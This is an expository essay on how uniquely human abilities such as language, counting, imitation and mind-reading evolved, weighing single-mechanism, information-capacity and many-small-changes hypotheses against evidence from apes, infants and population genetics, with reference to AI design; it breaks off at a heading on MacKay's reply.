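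A 2026 study compared Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* at Üçağızlı II Cave in Türkiye. Neanderthals lived there from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* until about 47,000 years ago. Mogensen (2026), in *Did our human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*, reports that the two species had very similar tools and ways of hunting. Both also collected the shells of one small species of sea snail, although many other kinds were available. The shells may have been ornaments, but the archaeologists have not established this.

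Miyagawa and colleagues accept that Neanderthals sometimes decorated their bodies and buried their dead, but argue that such behaviour became routine only in *Homo sapiens*, after about 100,000 years ago. Johannes Krause, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, thinks that *Homo sapiens* had better technology, because they soon settled farther north than Neanderthals had. But larger populations could explain the difference between occasional and routine behaviour as easily as better brains could.

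If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* inherited an ability from their common ancestor, it is at least half a million years old. But a shared ability is weaker evidence of common inheritance for these two populations than for humans and chimpanzees, because they met again after separating and either could have acquired a gene or a technique from the other. Hawks estimates that later Neanderthals got about six per cent of their genomes from African populations, through mixing some 250,000 years ago.

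### When people could first have spoken

Speech leaves no objects behind, so Miyagawa and colleagues dated language from the family tree of living people. Every human population has a language, and any healthy baby can learn any of them. The team reasons that if the capacity had evolved after populations began to separate, some people today should lack language or have something fundamentally different, so it must have evolved before the first separation.

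Geneticists generally identify that separation as the split between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and the ancestors of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 studies that estimated its date. Nine used whole genomes, three used the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, and three used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. In the whole-genome studies, the median upper estimate was 162,000 years ago and the median lower estimate was 108,000. The midpoint is 135,000 years ago, and the team gives a margin of about 20,000 years either way.

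This is only the latest date at which the capacity could have appeared. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make such speech about half a million years old. IFLScience's *Neanderthals And Denisovans Appear To Have Had The “Genetic Toolbox” For Language* (2026) reports genetic findings that support an early date. Such findings cannot show that Neanderthals talked, because a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it and on what a child hears.

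The reasoning about population splits also has a gap. All living people have rounded braincases, but Neubauer and colleagues date the modern shape to after the Khoisan split. If both sets of dates are right, a trait can become universal after populations have begun to separate, because neighbouring groups keep having children together, which spreads useful genes between populations. A gene for language could have spread the same way. That would have required a lot of mixing, so 135,000 years remains a reasonable latest date, though not a strict one.

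The argument also dates the potential for language, not its use. Children from every population can learn to read, so by the same logic the potential for reading is at least 135,000 years old, although people began reading only about 5,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and suppose that *Homo sapiens* had "language-ready" brains from its beginning, about 230,000 years ago. They propose that language itself triggered the spread of ornaments and engravings from about 100,000 years ago. The order of events is consistent with this, but also with any other cause that came before 100,000 years ago, such as denser populations.

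### Berwick and Chomsky's single mutation

Robert Berwick, a computer scientist, and Noam Chomsky, the linguist, hold that the core of language is one operation called *Merge*, which takes two items and forms a set from them. Applied to "the" and "dog", it gives {the, dog}. Merge can then combine that result with another word to give {saw, {the, dog}}, and so on without limit. They think a single mutation made this possible by slightly rewiring one person's brain. On their account, the first benefit was better private thought, and speech came later to express it.

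Berwick and Chomsky give two reasons for thinking that Merge, the ability to combine two items into a set, evolved in a single step. The first, from *All or nothing* (2019), is that an individual either has this ability or lacks it, so there was no halfway stage. The second is that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. They accept that language as a whole took many steps. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that supporters of Merge place its origin between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. A date of 80,000 years ago is well after the Khoisan split, so it conflicts with the argument of Miyagawa and colleagues.

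Martins and Boeckx (2019) reply in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that an operation can be simple to describe without having a simple biological basis. Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick (2014), who support Merge, warn in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* that evolutionary history can only suggest hypotheses about how a mental mechanism works, and that these have often been wrong.

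de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked whether one large mutation was really more probable than several smaller ones. They allowed about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most 10,000 to 15,000, with some calculations for 1,500, about the size of a group of hunter-gatherers who share a language.

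Geneticists measure the benefit of a mutation by its *selection coefficient*, s. People who carry the mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as people who do not, so s = 1 means twice as many. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by bad luck while it is rare. In the model, the probability that a single new mutation eventually spreads to everyone is approximately

P(spread) ≈ 1 − e<sup>−2s/(2+s)</sup>.

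This probability is about 3 per cent for a modest mutation (s = 1/30) and 49 per cent for a huge one (s = 1). The huge mutation is thus about fifteen times as likely to spread, which seems to favour Berwick and Chomsky's view.

But the mutation has to occur first, and large benefits are rare. De Boer and colleagues assumed that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which

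P(benefit of at least s) = e<sup>−αs</sup>,

where 1/α is the average benefit. Data on a virus gave averages between 1/53 and 1/37. They used 1/30, which is more generous to large mutations. With α = 30, the chance that a beneficial mutation doubles the number of children is e<sup>−30</sup>, or about one in ten trillion. A fifteenfold advantage in spreading cannot make up for that.

Simulated populations then accumulated random improvements until the total benefit reached 1. They typically got there in a limited number of steps, and nearly every run included at least one step with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. Small mutations take longer to spread, but several can spread at the same time, and if one dies out, another with a similar effect may follow. So even in a short period, evolution need not depend on a single change.

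The calculation relies on a small set of data from viruses, which may not apply to humans. The result also depends on how large a benefit Merge gave. If the benefit was only 0.1, about 5 per cent of beneficial mutations would be large enough, and an origin in one step would no longer be far-fetched. The calculation therefore refutes the claim that the time available favours a single mutation with an enormous benefit, but it does not show whether Merge can be divided into stages.

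### Reading and counting

Although language may have required new genes, reading did not. Writing is only about two hundred generations old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries.

Yet in literate people, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words, and it lies in nearly the same position in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, of whom 31 had learned to read as children, 22 had learned as adults and 10 could not read. The patch responded more strongly to written words in better readers, including those who had learned as adults. It also responded somewhat less to faces in better readers, perhaps because part of it had switched from faces to words.

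The brain area used for reading is older visual cortex that practice has adapted to a new use. Yet it occupies a consistent place, works quickly and can fail after a stroke while speech survives, as an area that evolved for reading might. So finding that a human ability has its own place in the brain is not, by itself, evidence that genes for it evolved.

Exact counting looks like a similar case. The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues showed that Pirahã adults could lay out a row of objects to match one they could see, but made more mistakes when they had to remember the number. The Mundurukú, also of Brazil, have number words up to about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that they were about as good as French speakers at approximate comparison and addition of large quantities, but much worse at exact subtraction with numbers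 they had no words for.

These peoples differ from French speakers in more than vocabulary, and they have less need of exact numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues addressed this problem in 2011 by studying deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults had jobs and used money in a society full of numbers, yet they did not reliably match sets of more than three objects. However, Brian Butterworth and colleagues reported in 2008 that Aboriginal Australian children whose languages had few number words did as well as English-speaking children on several number tasks. Number words may therefore be one of several aids to exact counting. Nobody has proposed a genetic difference between people who count and people who don't, and a child from any of these groups can learn arithmetic at school.

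### Heyes: imitation and mind-reading as inventions

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, extends this reasoning to abilities that most researchers had considered innate. She calls them *cognitive gadgets*, ways of thinking that children learn from other people, much as they learn to read. Her examples include imitation, language and *mind-reading*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. On her account, cultural evolution changes the mechanisms of thought as well as its contents.

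Genes still play a part in Heyes's account. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes her "genetic starter kit", which makes human infants more tolerant of and attentive to others than young apes are, and generally better at learning and self-control. None of these traits is specific to one cognitive gadget. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* attributes to Heyes the view that small changes to an ape-like mind were enough to start the cultural process.

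Imitation is Heyes's most fully developed example. To copy a raised eyebrow, a child has to connect the sight of someone else's eyebrow with a movement of their own face, which they cannot see. Heyes argues that children learn these connections by ordinary association, as the review *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* summarises, whereas many psychologists thought imitation required an inborn mechanism. A parent copies a baby's raised eyebrow, or the baby moves in front of a mirror, and after many repetitions the baby associates the sight with the movement.

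This explanation predicts that experience can reverse the connections, which the theory of an inborn copying device does not. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained adults to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Before training, watching a finger move primed the muscles of the same finger, but afterwards it primed those of the other finger. The result shows that learning can overwrite the connections in adults, but not that learning creates them in babies.

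Heyes and Chris Frith compare learning to read minds with learning to read print. On their account, adults talk to children about what people think, want and pretend, and the children learn from this to interpret behaviour in those terms. If so, children who get little of this talk should be slow to understand false beliefs. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign well are indeed years behind on standard false-belief tests.

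### Infants and Nicaraguan Sign Language

Abilities that appear before a child has had much chance to learn count against Heyes's view. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out his tongue. But in a 2016 study, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times between the ages of one and nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any gesture. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when an adult did something else.

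The evidence on early mind-reading is also divided. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants a person who had not seen a toy being moved. The infants looked longer when she reached for the toy's true location, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Several later attempts to replicate such results failed. The great apes in Krupenye and Kano's experiments are better evidence against Heyes, because they also anticipated such mistakes and apes do not explain beliefs to their young. Her account could still be right if apes and infants have a simple version of mind-reading and culture supplies the explicit one. But then much less of mind-reading would be a human invention than the comparison with print implies.

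In experiments, older infants copy even pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. This tendency would help a child learn customs whose purpose is not obvious. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* questions how far such experiments reveal an evolved adaptation for culture, because they do not show where the tendency came from.

Nicaraguan Sign Language presents a harder problem for Heyes. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and had only home-made gestures. New schools in Managua then brought deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began to sign to one another and created a language. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared signers who had joined the community at different times, asking each to describe a cartoon in which a cat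 rolls down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Later groups of signers increasingly used separate signs for "roll" and "down", one after the other.

No adult had taught the children to divide the event this way. They gave the language more structure than it had when they received it, which is hard to explain if they were only copying. This fits the view that children are born disposed to form languages out of separate parts.

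However, the language needed a community to develop, and it became more systematic as new children learned from older ones. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith produced a similar effect in 2008 by having adults learn an invented language and pass it on in a chain. Over ten generations of learners, the language acquired regular parts without anyone intending it. The adults already spoke a language and may have brought their habits to the task, so the experiment does not show that general learning is enough to produce this structure.

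Evidence from Nicaragua also supports Heyes's view. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported that the earliest signers, who had few signs for mental states, did poorly as adults on a test of understanding false beliefs. Two years later they had learned more such signs and did better. The most reasonable reading is that children bring a strong disposition towards language, and that some of what adults do with language, including explicit reasoning about beliefs, depends on what their community has developed.

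### How much cumulative culture explains

Humans use imitation, whatever its origin, to accumulate knowledge until they have technology that nobody could reinvent alone. Chimpanzees also have local traditions, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence that they have built on one another's inventions to make anything more complex than tools with three parts.

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that this process accounts for much of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees. Science and advanced technology arose well after the human line split from the chimpanzees, in the thousands of years between early humans and people today. He presumes that the potential of individual brains was roughly constant over that time. Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer therefore means comparing an individual animal with the product of a whole society.

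A 2007 study of young children and apes gives some support to this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests of space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On tests of social learning, communication and reading others' intentions, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about a third of the time. However, the children already had two years of human upbringing, and the testers were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

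Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn engineering, so cumulative culture cannot explain human abilities without some biological difference. But with cumulative culture, that difference can be small. Suppose each skilled toolmaker has ten pupils, and each pupil has a 9 per cent chance of mastering the craft. Each master then leaves 0.9 successors on average, and the craft dies out. At 11 per cent, the average is 1.1, and the craft spreads. A slight improvement in learning can therefore let a species keep and improve inventions it would otherwise lose.

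Genes may also have changed in response to culture. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* asks, in answer to Klein, whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. Dairy farming is the clearest example of culture leading to genetic change. People kept milk animals first, and mutations that let adults digest milk then became common among their descendants. Once people depended on speech, mutations that made it quicker to learn could have spread in the same way. De Boer and colleagues favour this kind of joint evolution for language.

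### Three ways for an ability to be recent

The first premise of the argument for a small human addition is that the abilities which set humans apart are recent. This premise combines three findings, because an ability can be recent biologically, culturally, or in *performance*, which means only that the earliest evidence of anyone using it is recent. Archaeology mainly dates performance, and its dates are the latest that an ability could have first been used, since earlier traces may have decayed.

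Reading is recent but needed no new brain design, which shows that only biological recency bears directly on how much new design there was. Engraving regular patterns may also have needed no new design, because people with brains of modern size had lived in Africa for some 200,000 years before anyone made the engravings at Blombos. The rounding of the braincase is probably biologically recent, but nobody has tied it to a particular ability. The genetic changes behind language could have come at any time from the split with chimpanzees to about 135,000 years ago. Language may therefore have had millions of years to evolve, far longer than the date of the first engravings suggests.

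If culture contributed a lot to human abilities, the second premise, that evolution added only a little new brain design, can be easier to accept, because a slight change in how infants learn could have had enormous effects. But a large cultural contribution also weakens the inference from that premise to the conclusion that the search would be manageable. An engineer who found the small change would have a machine that learns readily from others, but would still need to supply what humans took many thousands of years to work out. Language models get much of this from human text.

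## Whether humans gained a new mechanism or more of an old one

Culture alone cannot explain what sets humans apart, so the brain's inherited design must have changed in the human lineage. Evolution could have added one new mechanism, enlarged the mechanisms that apes already had, or altered many of them slightly.

| Hypothesis | What comparing humans with apes should show | Advice to an AI designer |
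|---|---|---|
| One new mechanism | Apes fail every task that needs it, however long they train, and match humans elsewhere | Find the missing part |
| More information capacity | Humans do better at almost everything, including simple memory tasks, and apes fail as tasks get longer | Enlarge the system |
| Many small changes | Humans have many separate advantages, and genetic disorders damage some and spare others | Expect a long list |

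*Information capacity* is the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. It is a quantity, not an ability such as planning or counting.

### Recursion and nested structures

In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) made the best-known proposal for a single new mechanism. They separated language in the broad sense, which includes hearing, speaking and having concepts to talk about, from a narrow core of grammatical computation. They suggested that this core consists only of *recursion* and is the only part of language that other animals lack. A recursive rule can apply to its own output. Putting "Mary thinks that" in front of "it is raining" makes a new sentence, which can follow "John says that", and so on without end. Merge, which Berwick and Chomsky attribute to a single mutation, is a rule of this kind.

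On this account, working memory only limits how people use language, by restricting how complex their sentences can be. Like lung capacity, which limits the length of spoken sentences, it is not part of the language faculty.

Hauser and colleagues support their proposal with experiments on number and sequences. Chimpanzees who learned the numerals up to nine took about as long to learn each new numeral as the one before. Children struggle with "one", "two" and "three", then at about three and a half they understand how all the later numbers work. However, children usually learn to recite the list before they know what the words mean, whereas the chimpanzees learned the numerals one at a time. This difference in teaching may explain part of the difference in learning.

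In the other experiment, Fitch and Hauser played syllables to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The tamarins learned an alternating pattern such as ABAB, but failed in three experiments to learn a pattern in which a run of As precedes an equal run of Bs, as in AABB. Human adults learned both. In their reply, *The faculty of language* (2005), the psychologist Pinker and the linguist Jackendoff point out that a female voice spoke the A syllables and a male voice the B syllables, so people could have succeeded by counting the syllables in each voice, without recursion.

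In *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, Dehaene extends the idea beyond language. He thinks animals can learn which item follows another, group items into chunks, remember their positions and recognise patterns such as ABA. He doubts that they can easily learn nested structures, in which groups contain other groups. The word "unlockable" has such a structure, and means either "impossible to lock" or "possible to unlock", depending on which parts are grouped first.

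In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues describe tests of this idea. People watched a sequence that visited the eight corners of an octagon and tried to reproduce it. They made errors on more than half of the irregular sequences but did much better when the path formed zigzags or squares. The difficulty depended on the length of the path's shortest description in a small language with instructions such as "repeat" and "reflect". Preschool children and Mundurukú adults with little schooling also used these regularities to anticipate the next location.

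Baboons seem to lack this sensitivity to regular shapes. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues asked people and baboons to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. People found this much easier when the other five were squares than when they were irregular, but regularity made little difference to the baboons.

Even if nested structures are what is new in humans, they may not come from one new part of the brain. Dehaene and colleagues argue that language, mathematics and music each have their own nested structures, in partly different brain circuits. In that case, evolution changed something that many circuits share, and an AI designer should look for a principle that works in several parts of a system.

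### Shared intentions

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who spent two decades comparing apes and children, thinks the decisive change was social. He proposes that humans evolved *shared intentionality*, the ability and desire to form a goal with someone else and to attend to things together, and that teaching, language and cumulative culture grew from it.

In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play cooperative games with toddlers and with three young chimpanzees, then stop partway through. The toddlers tried to bring the adult back into the game, but the chimpanzees did not. Three chimpanzees are too few to establish what the species can do, though the result fits Tomasello's idea that only the children saw the game as something they were doing together.

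Tomasello's proposal also predicts that young children should be ahead of apes at social tasks before they are ahead at physical ones. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a comparison of apes and two-year-olds designed to test this. Each participant took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

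| Task | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) | Orangutans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging which quantity is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
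| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit Tomasello's prediction closely, but the contrast is less clear in the separate tasks. The overall social score averages three scales, one of which consisted only of copying a solution, with three trials per participant. That task accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children's average would be about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 49. The tie on physical tasks also depends on the choice of tasks, because the children's lead on some offset the chimpanzees' lead on others.

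Herrmann and colleagues found that the children were better than the apes at judging hidden physical causes, such as food rattling in a cup. They therefore considered whether humans are distinctive in understanding unseen causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. This would still be one new mechanism, but not a specifically social one. The researchers also checked whether shyness had lowered the apes' scores. The apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to their social scores.

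### More information capacity

The candidates for a single mechanism now include recursion, nested symbols, shared intentions and relations between relations, the last proposed by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call these "silver bullet" theories. They object that a special mechanism for grammar would not explain tools, nor would one for reading minds explain mathematics. They add that each group of researchers tends to find what makes humans unique in the subject it studies.

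The main objection to the experiments is that an ape could fail them either because it lacks the mechanism for comparing relations or because it cannot remember the problem. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, and an ape that cannot keep all four in mind will fail the test even if it has the mechanism. To show that the mechanism is missing, an experimenter would first have to show that the ape could remember the problem.

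Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore collected results from tasks that need no grammar, analogy or understanding of other minds. In one task, the animal sees three objects and gets food for choosing the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, monkeys 3,508, and children aged three to five about 200. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

Memory shows similar differences. Monkeys forget items in a list about three times as fast as humans, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys. Baboons reproduce sequences of three or four locations better than chance, while people manage six. In another experiment, macaques took 400 trials to learn to distinguish sequences that people learned in 30. No theory of a special mechanism for language or social life predicts these gaps.

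A bonobo and a child who had similar language training from the age of three months provide a more natural comparison. During nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed near 1.15. Yet the bonobo understood more than he could produce, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. He had particular trouble with requests such as giving Kelly the peas and the sweet potatoes. These requests have a simple structure but more things to remember, so his trouble fits a memory limit better than a lack of grammar.

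The theory also explains how a gradual increase could produce an abrupt difference. Many rules involve at least four items, so a learner that can hold only three in mind will miss them all, and one that can hold four may discover many at once. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, children cross this threshold between the ages of three and five. At those ages, the ability to combine several relations accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in scores on false-belief tests. However, in another study they cite, explicit reasoning about four-part relations emerges at age 11, so the timing depends on how researchers test it.

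Some findings fit this theory less well. Chimpanzees with a year's practice remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, though they were worse with six. The results for children in Herrmann's study are a more serious problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that apes can do roughly what children can do until about three, which would explain the tie on physical tasks. They also argue that learning from a demonstration takes more information capacity than learning alone, because the learner cannot control the pace. But if two-year-olds have no more information capacity than apes, both should fail to learn from a demanding demonstration, and the children copied the solution 86 per cent of the time. A stronger tendency to attend to people, or two years of human upbringing, seems to explain the children's advantage better.

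The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Dehaene's octagon experiments show that people remember a long sequence more easily when they can describe it briefly, so humans might do well on memory tests because they form nested descriptions, rather than the reverse. Similarly, a child may learn the odd-one-out task quickly by putting the rule into words. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that nobody has a direct, general measure of information capacity and that researchers still need to test whether this capacity causes the human advantages.

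### Counting neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi think evolution raised information capacity mainly by adding neurons to the cortex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made neuron counts much easier to compare by developing a method that turns brain tissue into a uniform soup, so that researchers can count the cell nuclei in a small sample. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that four human brains had about 86 billion neurons on average, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum.

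Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain because it has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large. In primates it is only about 11 times as large. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing some 35 kilograms. Primate brains scaled this way long before the human line began.

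| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion |
| Human | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 7 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 1.7 billion |
| Raven (equivalent region) | 1.2 billion |

The raven's neuron count helps explain why crows and their relatives often do as well as monkeys despite their tiny brains. The pilot whale's count is hard to reconcile with a theory based on numbers alone, although it comes from a different counting method. Whales might lack the hands, upbringing or connections between neurons needed to turn a large cortex into human abilities, but then more neurons would not be enough. Similar totals also do not rule out a new mechanism, because a neuron count does not show how the neurons are connected.

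Researchers also dispute whether all parts of the human brain grew in proportion. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and self-control. In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that it contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in humans, as in other primates. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues found that its share of cortical volume is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The two groups used different measures and drew the region's boundary differently. Even a 1.2-fold increase is modest compared with the growth of the whole brain.

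In many mammals, including humans, the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and learn sequences, has about four neurons for each one in the cortex. Yet in 2014 Robert Barton and Chris Venditti reported that the cerebellum had grown unusually fast relative to the cortex in the apes, including humans. If they are right, parts of the brain expanded at different rates. But the change began in the ancestors of all living apes, so it cannot by itself explain how humans differ from chimpanzees.

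### Many small changes

Pinker and Jackendoff agree with Hauser and colleagues that language evolved on the human line, but argue that it evolved piecemeal, through natural selection for better communication. They list parts of language that do not involve recursion. Speakers know some 50,000 words, each linking a sound to a meaning and to rules for combining it with other words. They control the tongue and lips far more precisely than any other primate. Many languages make verbs agree with their subjects or mark a noun's role with a case ending. Case endings cannot be nested inside one another the way sentences can.

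According to the linguist Daniel Everett, the Pirahã language has no recursive sentences, although other linguists dispute this. If Everett is right, a language can lack recursion and still be far richer than any animal's calls. This would not show that Pirahã speakers lack the mechanism for recursion, since their children can learn Portuguese, which has recursive sentences.

Genetic disorders can help distinguish the theories. If recursion were the only new part of language, some inherited disorder might remove recursion and leave speech and words intact. Pinker and Jackendoff knew of no such disorder. People with a damaged copy of the gene *FOXP2* have trouble with several parts of grammar and with making sequences of mouth and face movements. Pinker and Jackendoff cited evidence that natural selection had recently favoured the human version of this gene, but in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson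 and colleagues found no sign of such selection in a larger and more diverse sample. The symptoms still suggest that language depends on genes with several effects, though they do not show how many genes changed in the human lineage.

Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that many of the examples were irrelevant to their original argument. They had defined the narrow faculty as whatever is unique both to humans and to language, so an ability that people also use outside language would not count against their claim. This defence holds under their definition, but it makes the proposal less useful to an engineer, who needs everything humans have that apes lack, whether or not it is specific to language.

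Cantlon and Piantadosi object that a theory of many changes can be made to explain anything by adding another change. That is a fair objection to a list drawn up after the fact, but evolution has produced new abilities through many changes before. Upright walking involved changes to the foot, knee, pelvis, spine and skull, and none of them was enough on its own to make an ape bipedal.

### Can more memory produce nested structures?

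Suppose a learner has to close three kinds of bracket in the correct order. If it sees ( [ {, it should answer } ] ). It could memorise the answer to every possible opening. There are 3<sup>d</sup> openings with d levels of nesting, so each extra level triples the number of answers it has to store: 27 for three levels, 81 for four and 6,561 for eight.

Another learner uses a rule. It closes the most recent open bracket, crosses it off, and repeats. It needs to remember only the brackets that are still open, so each extra level takes one more place in memory. But having enough memory does not give a learner this rule. A learner that closes the *oldest* bracket first needs the same number of places, but it answers ( [ { with ) ] }, which is wrong. More memory alone only lets a learner of short lists learn longer ones.

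Memory could still help a learner to *discover* the rule. The sequence AB fits both an alternating pattern and a nested one, and a learner can tell them apart only after seeing four items, ABAB for the first or AABB for the second. Cantlon and Piantadosi studied this with a program that searches for the shortest rule to produce a given sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would do best to memorise it. Useful rules appeared only when the program could store more than four or five items.

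But the program already had instructions for pairing, repeating and recursion. The simulation therefore shows that a small memory can hide the ability to build nested rules, but it doesn't show that a larger memory can create that ability.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a fixed amount of memory could handle, which excludes nested patterns of unlimited depth. However, a fixed memory ten times as large is still fixed, so the theorem does not separate humans from apes. People also soon reach their limit with nesting, as in the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

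The answer therefore depends on whether apes and monkeys already have some way to build nested rules. The macaques' success at nesting brackets after extra training suggests that they do. In 2018 Xinjian Jiang, Dehaene and colleagues trained macaques to reproduce a series of locations in reverse order, which, like closing nested brackets, requires starting with the most recent item. The monkeys extended the rule to longer sequences, but they needed very extensive training, whereas preschool children needed only a few demonstrations.

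These results are evidence against the claim that only humans can form nested sequences. They do not show whether children learn faster because they have more memory or a stronger inborn tendency to look for nesting. Experimenters could test this by leaving the open brackets visible on a screen. If memory is the obstacle, macaques should then learn the rule almost as quickly as children.

### What a designer would have to find

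If humans gained one new mechanism, adding it to a suitable machine should improve language, mathematics and other abilities together. The mechanism could be hard to find even if it is simple. If Berwick and Chomsky are right that a mind either has Merge or lacks it, a search would have no partial successes to guide it.

If the information-capacity hypothesis is right, the genetic instructions for what humans gained could be very short. One extra round of division among the cells that produce neurons would roughly double the number of neurons, and the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee cortex. A designer could likewise enlarge an existing AI system, and Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the success of larger neural networks as support. But enlarging a system helps only if it already learns in the right way. The bracket learner that memorises every answer, for example,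 would still learn poorly at any practical size.

A long list of small changes would take more work to reproduce, and no single discovery would complete the machine. But each change might help on its own, so a designer could add them one at a time and keep the ones that do. The second premise of the original argument, that evolution added only a little design, would be harder to defend.

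## How much new brain design could evolve in the time available

Natural selection had only about six million years to add anything new to the human line's genome. Selection adds information to a species because some animals leave more offspring than others, and a species can lose only so many offspring. This limits how much new design information, the inherited plan of a brain measured in bits, can accumulate in each generation. This limit is the best support for the second premise, that evolution could add only a small amount of brain design, but theorists have disagreed since the 1990s about how large the limit is.

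### One bit per generation

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), by Robert Worden of University College London, restates a bound he first published in 1995. He counts the information in an animal's observable body and behaviour, not in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice.

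A simple version of the bound comes from counting survivors. Suppose a new feature of the brain requires B yes-or-no choices to come out right. If the choices start at random, a fraction 2<sup>−B</sup> of the population has the right combination. Suppose also that one offspring in 2<sup>k</sup> survives to breed. Even if every death falls on an animal with a wrong combination, the fraction with the right one can grow at most 2<sup>k</sup>-fold in a generation. After T generations it is at most

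2<sup>kT − B</sup>,

which reaches 1 only when kT is at least B. Selection therefore supplies at most k bits per generation. If a pair has four offspring and two of them breed, k is 1. If a pair has sixteen and two breed, k is 3, an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

At 25 years per generation, 6.5 million years is 260,000 generations. At one bit per generation, that is 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text.

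The brain's share should be smaller, because teeth, hips and immune defences were evolving too, and many animals die by accident. Much of selection also goes into removing harmful mutations, since mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in every 100 million per generation. For illustration, Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the nervous system. At that rate, the human line could have gained about 3 kilobytes of brain design.

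Animals with brains have lived through about 100 million generations, so at a tenth of a bit per generation, evolution could have added at most 10 million bits of brain design. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last two million years, less than 1 per cent of that time, and Worden concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates. This doesn't follow, because the bound gives only the maximum that could have evolved in each period, and the ratio of two maximums does not limit the ratio of the actual amounts. If earlier brain evolution stayed far below its maximum while the human line came close to its own, the new share could be much larger.

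### MacKay's reply

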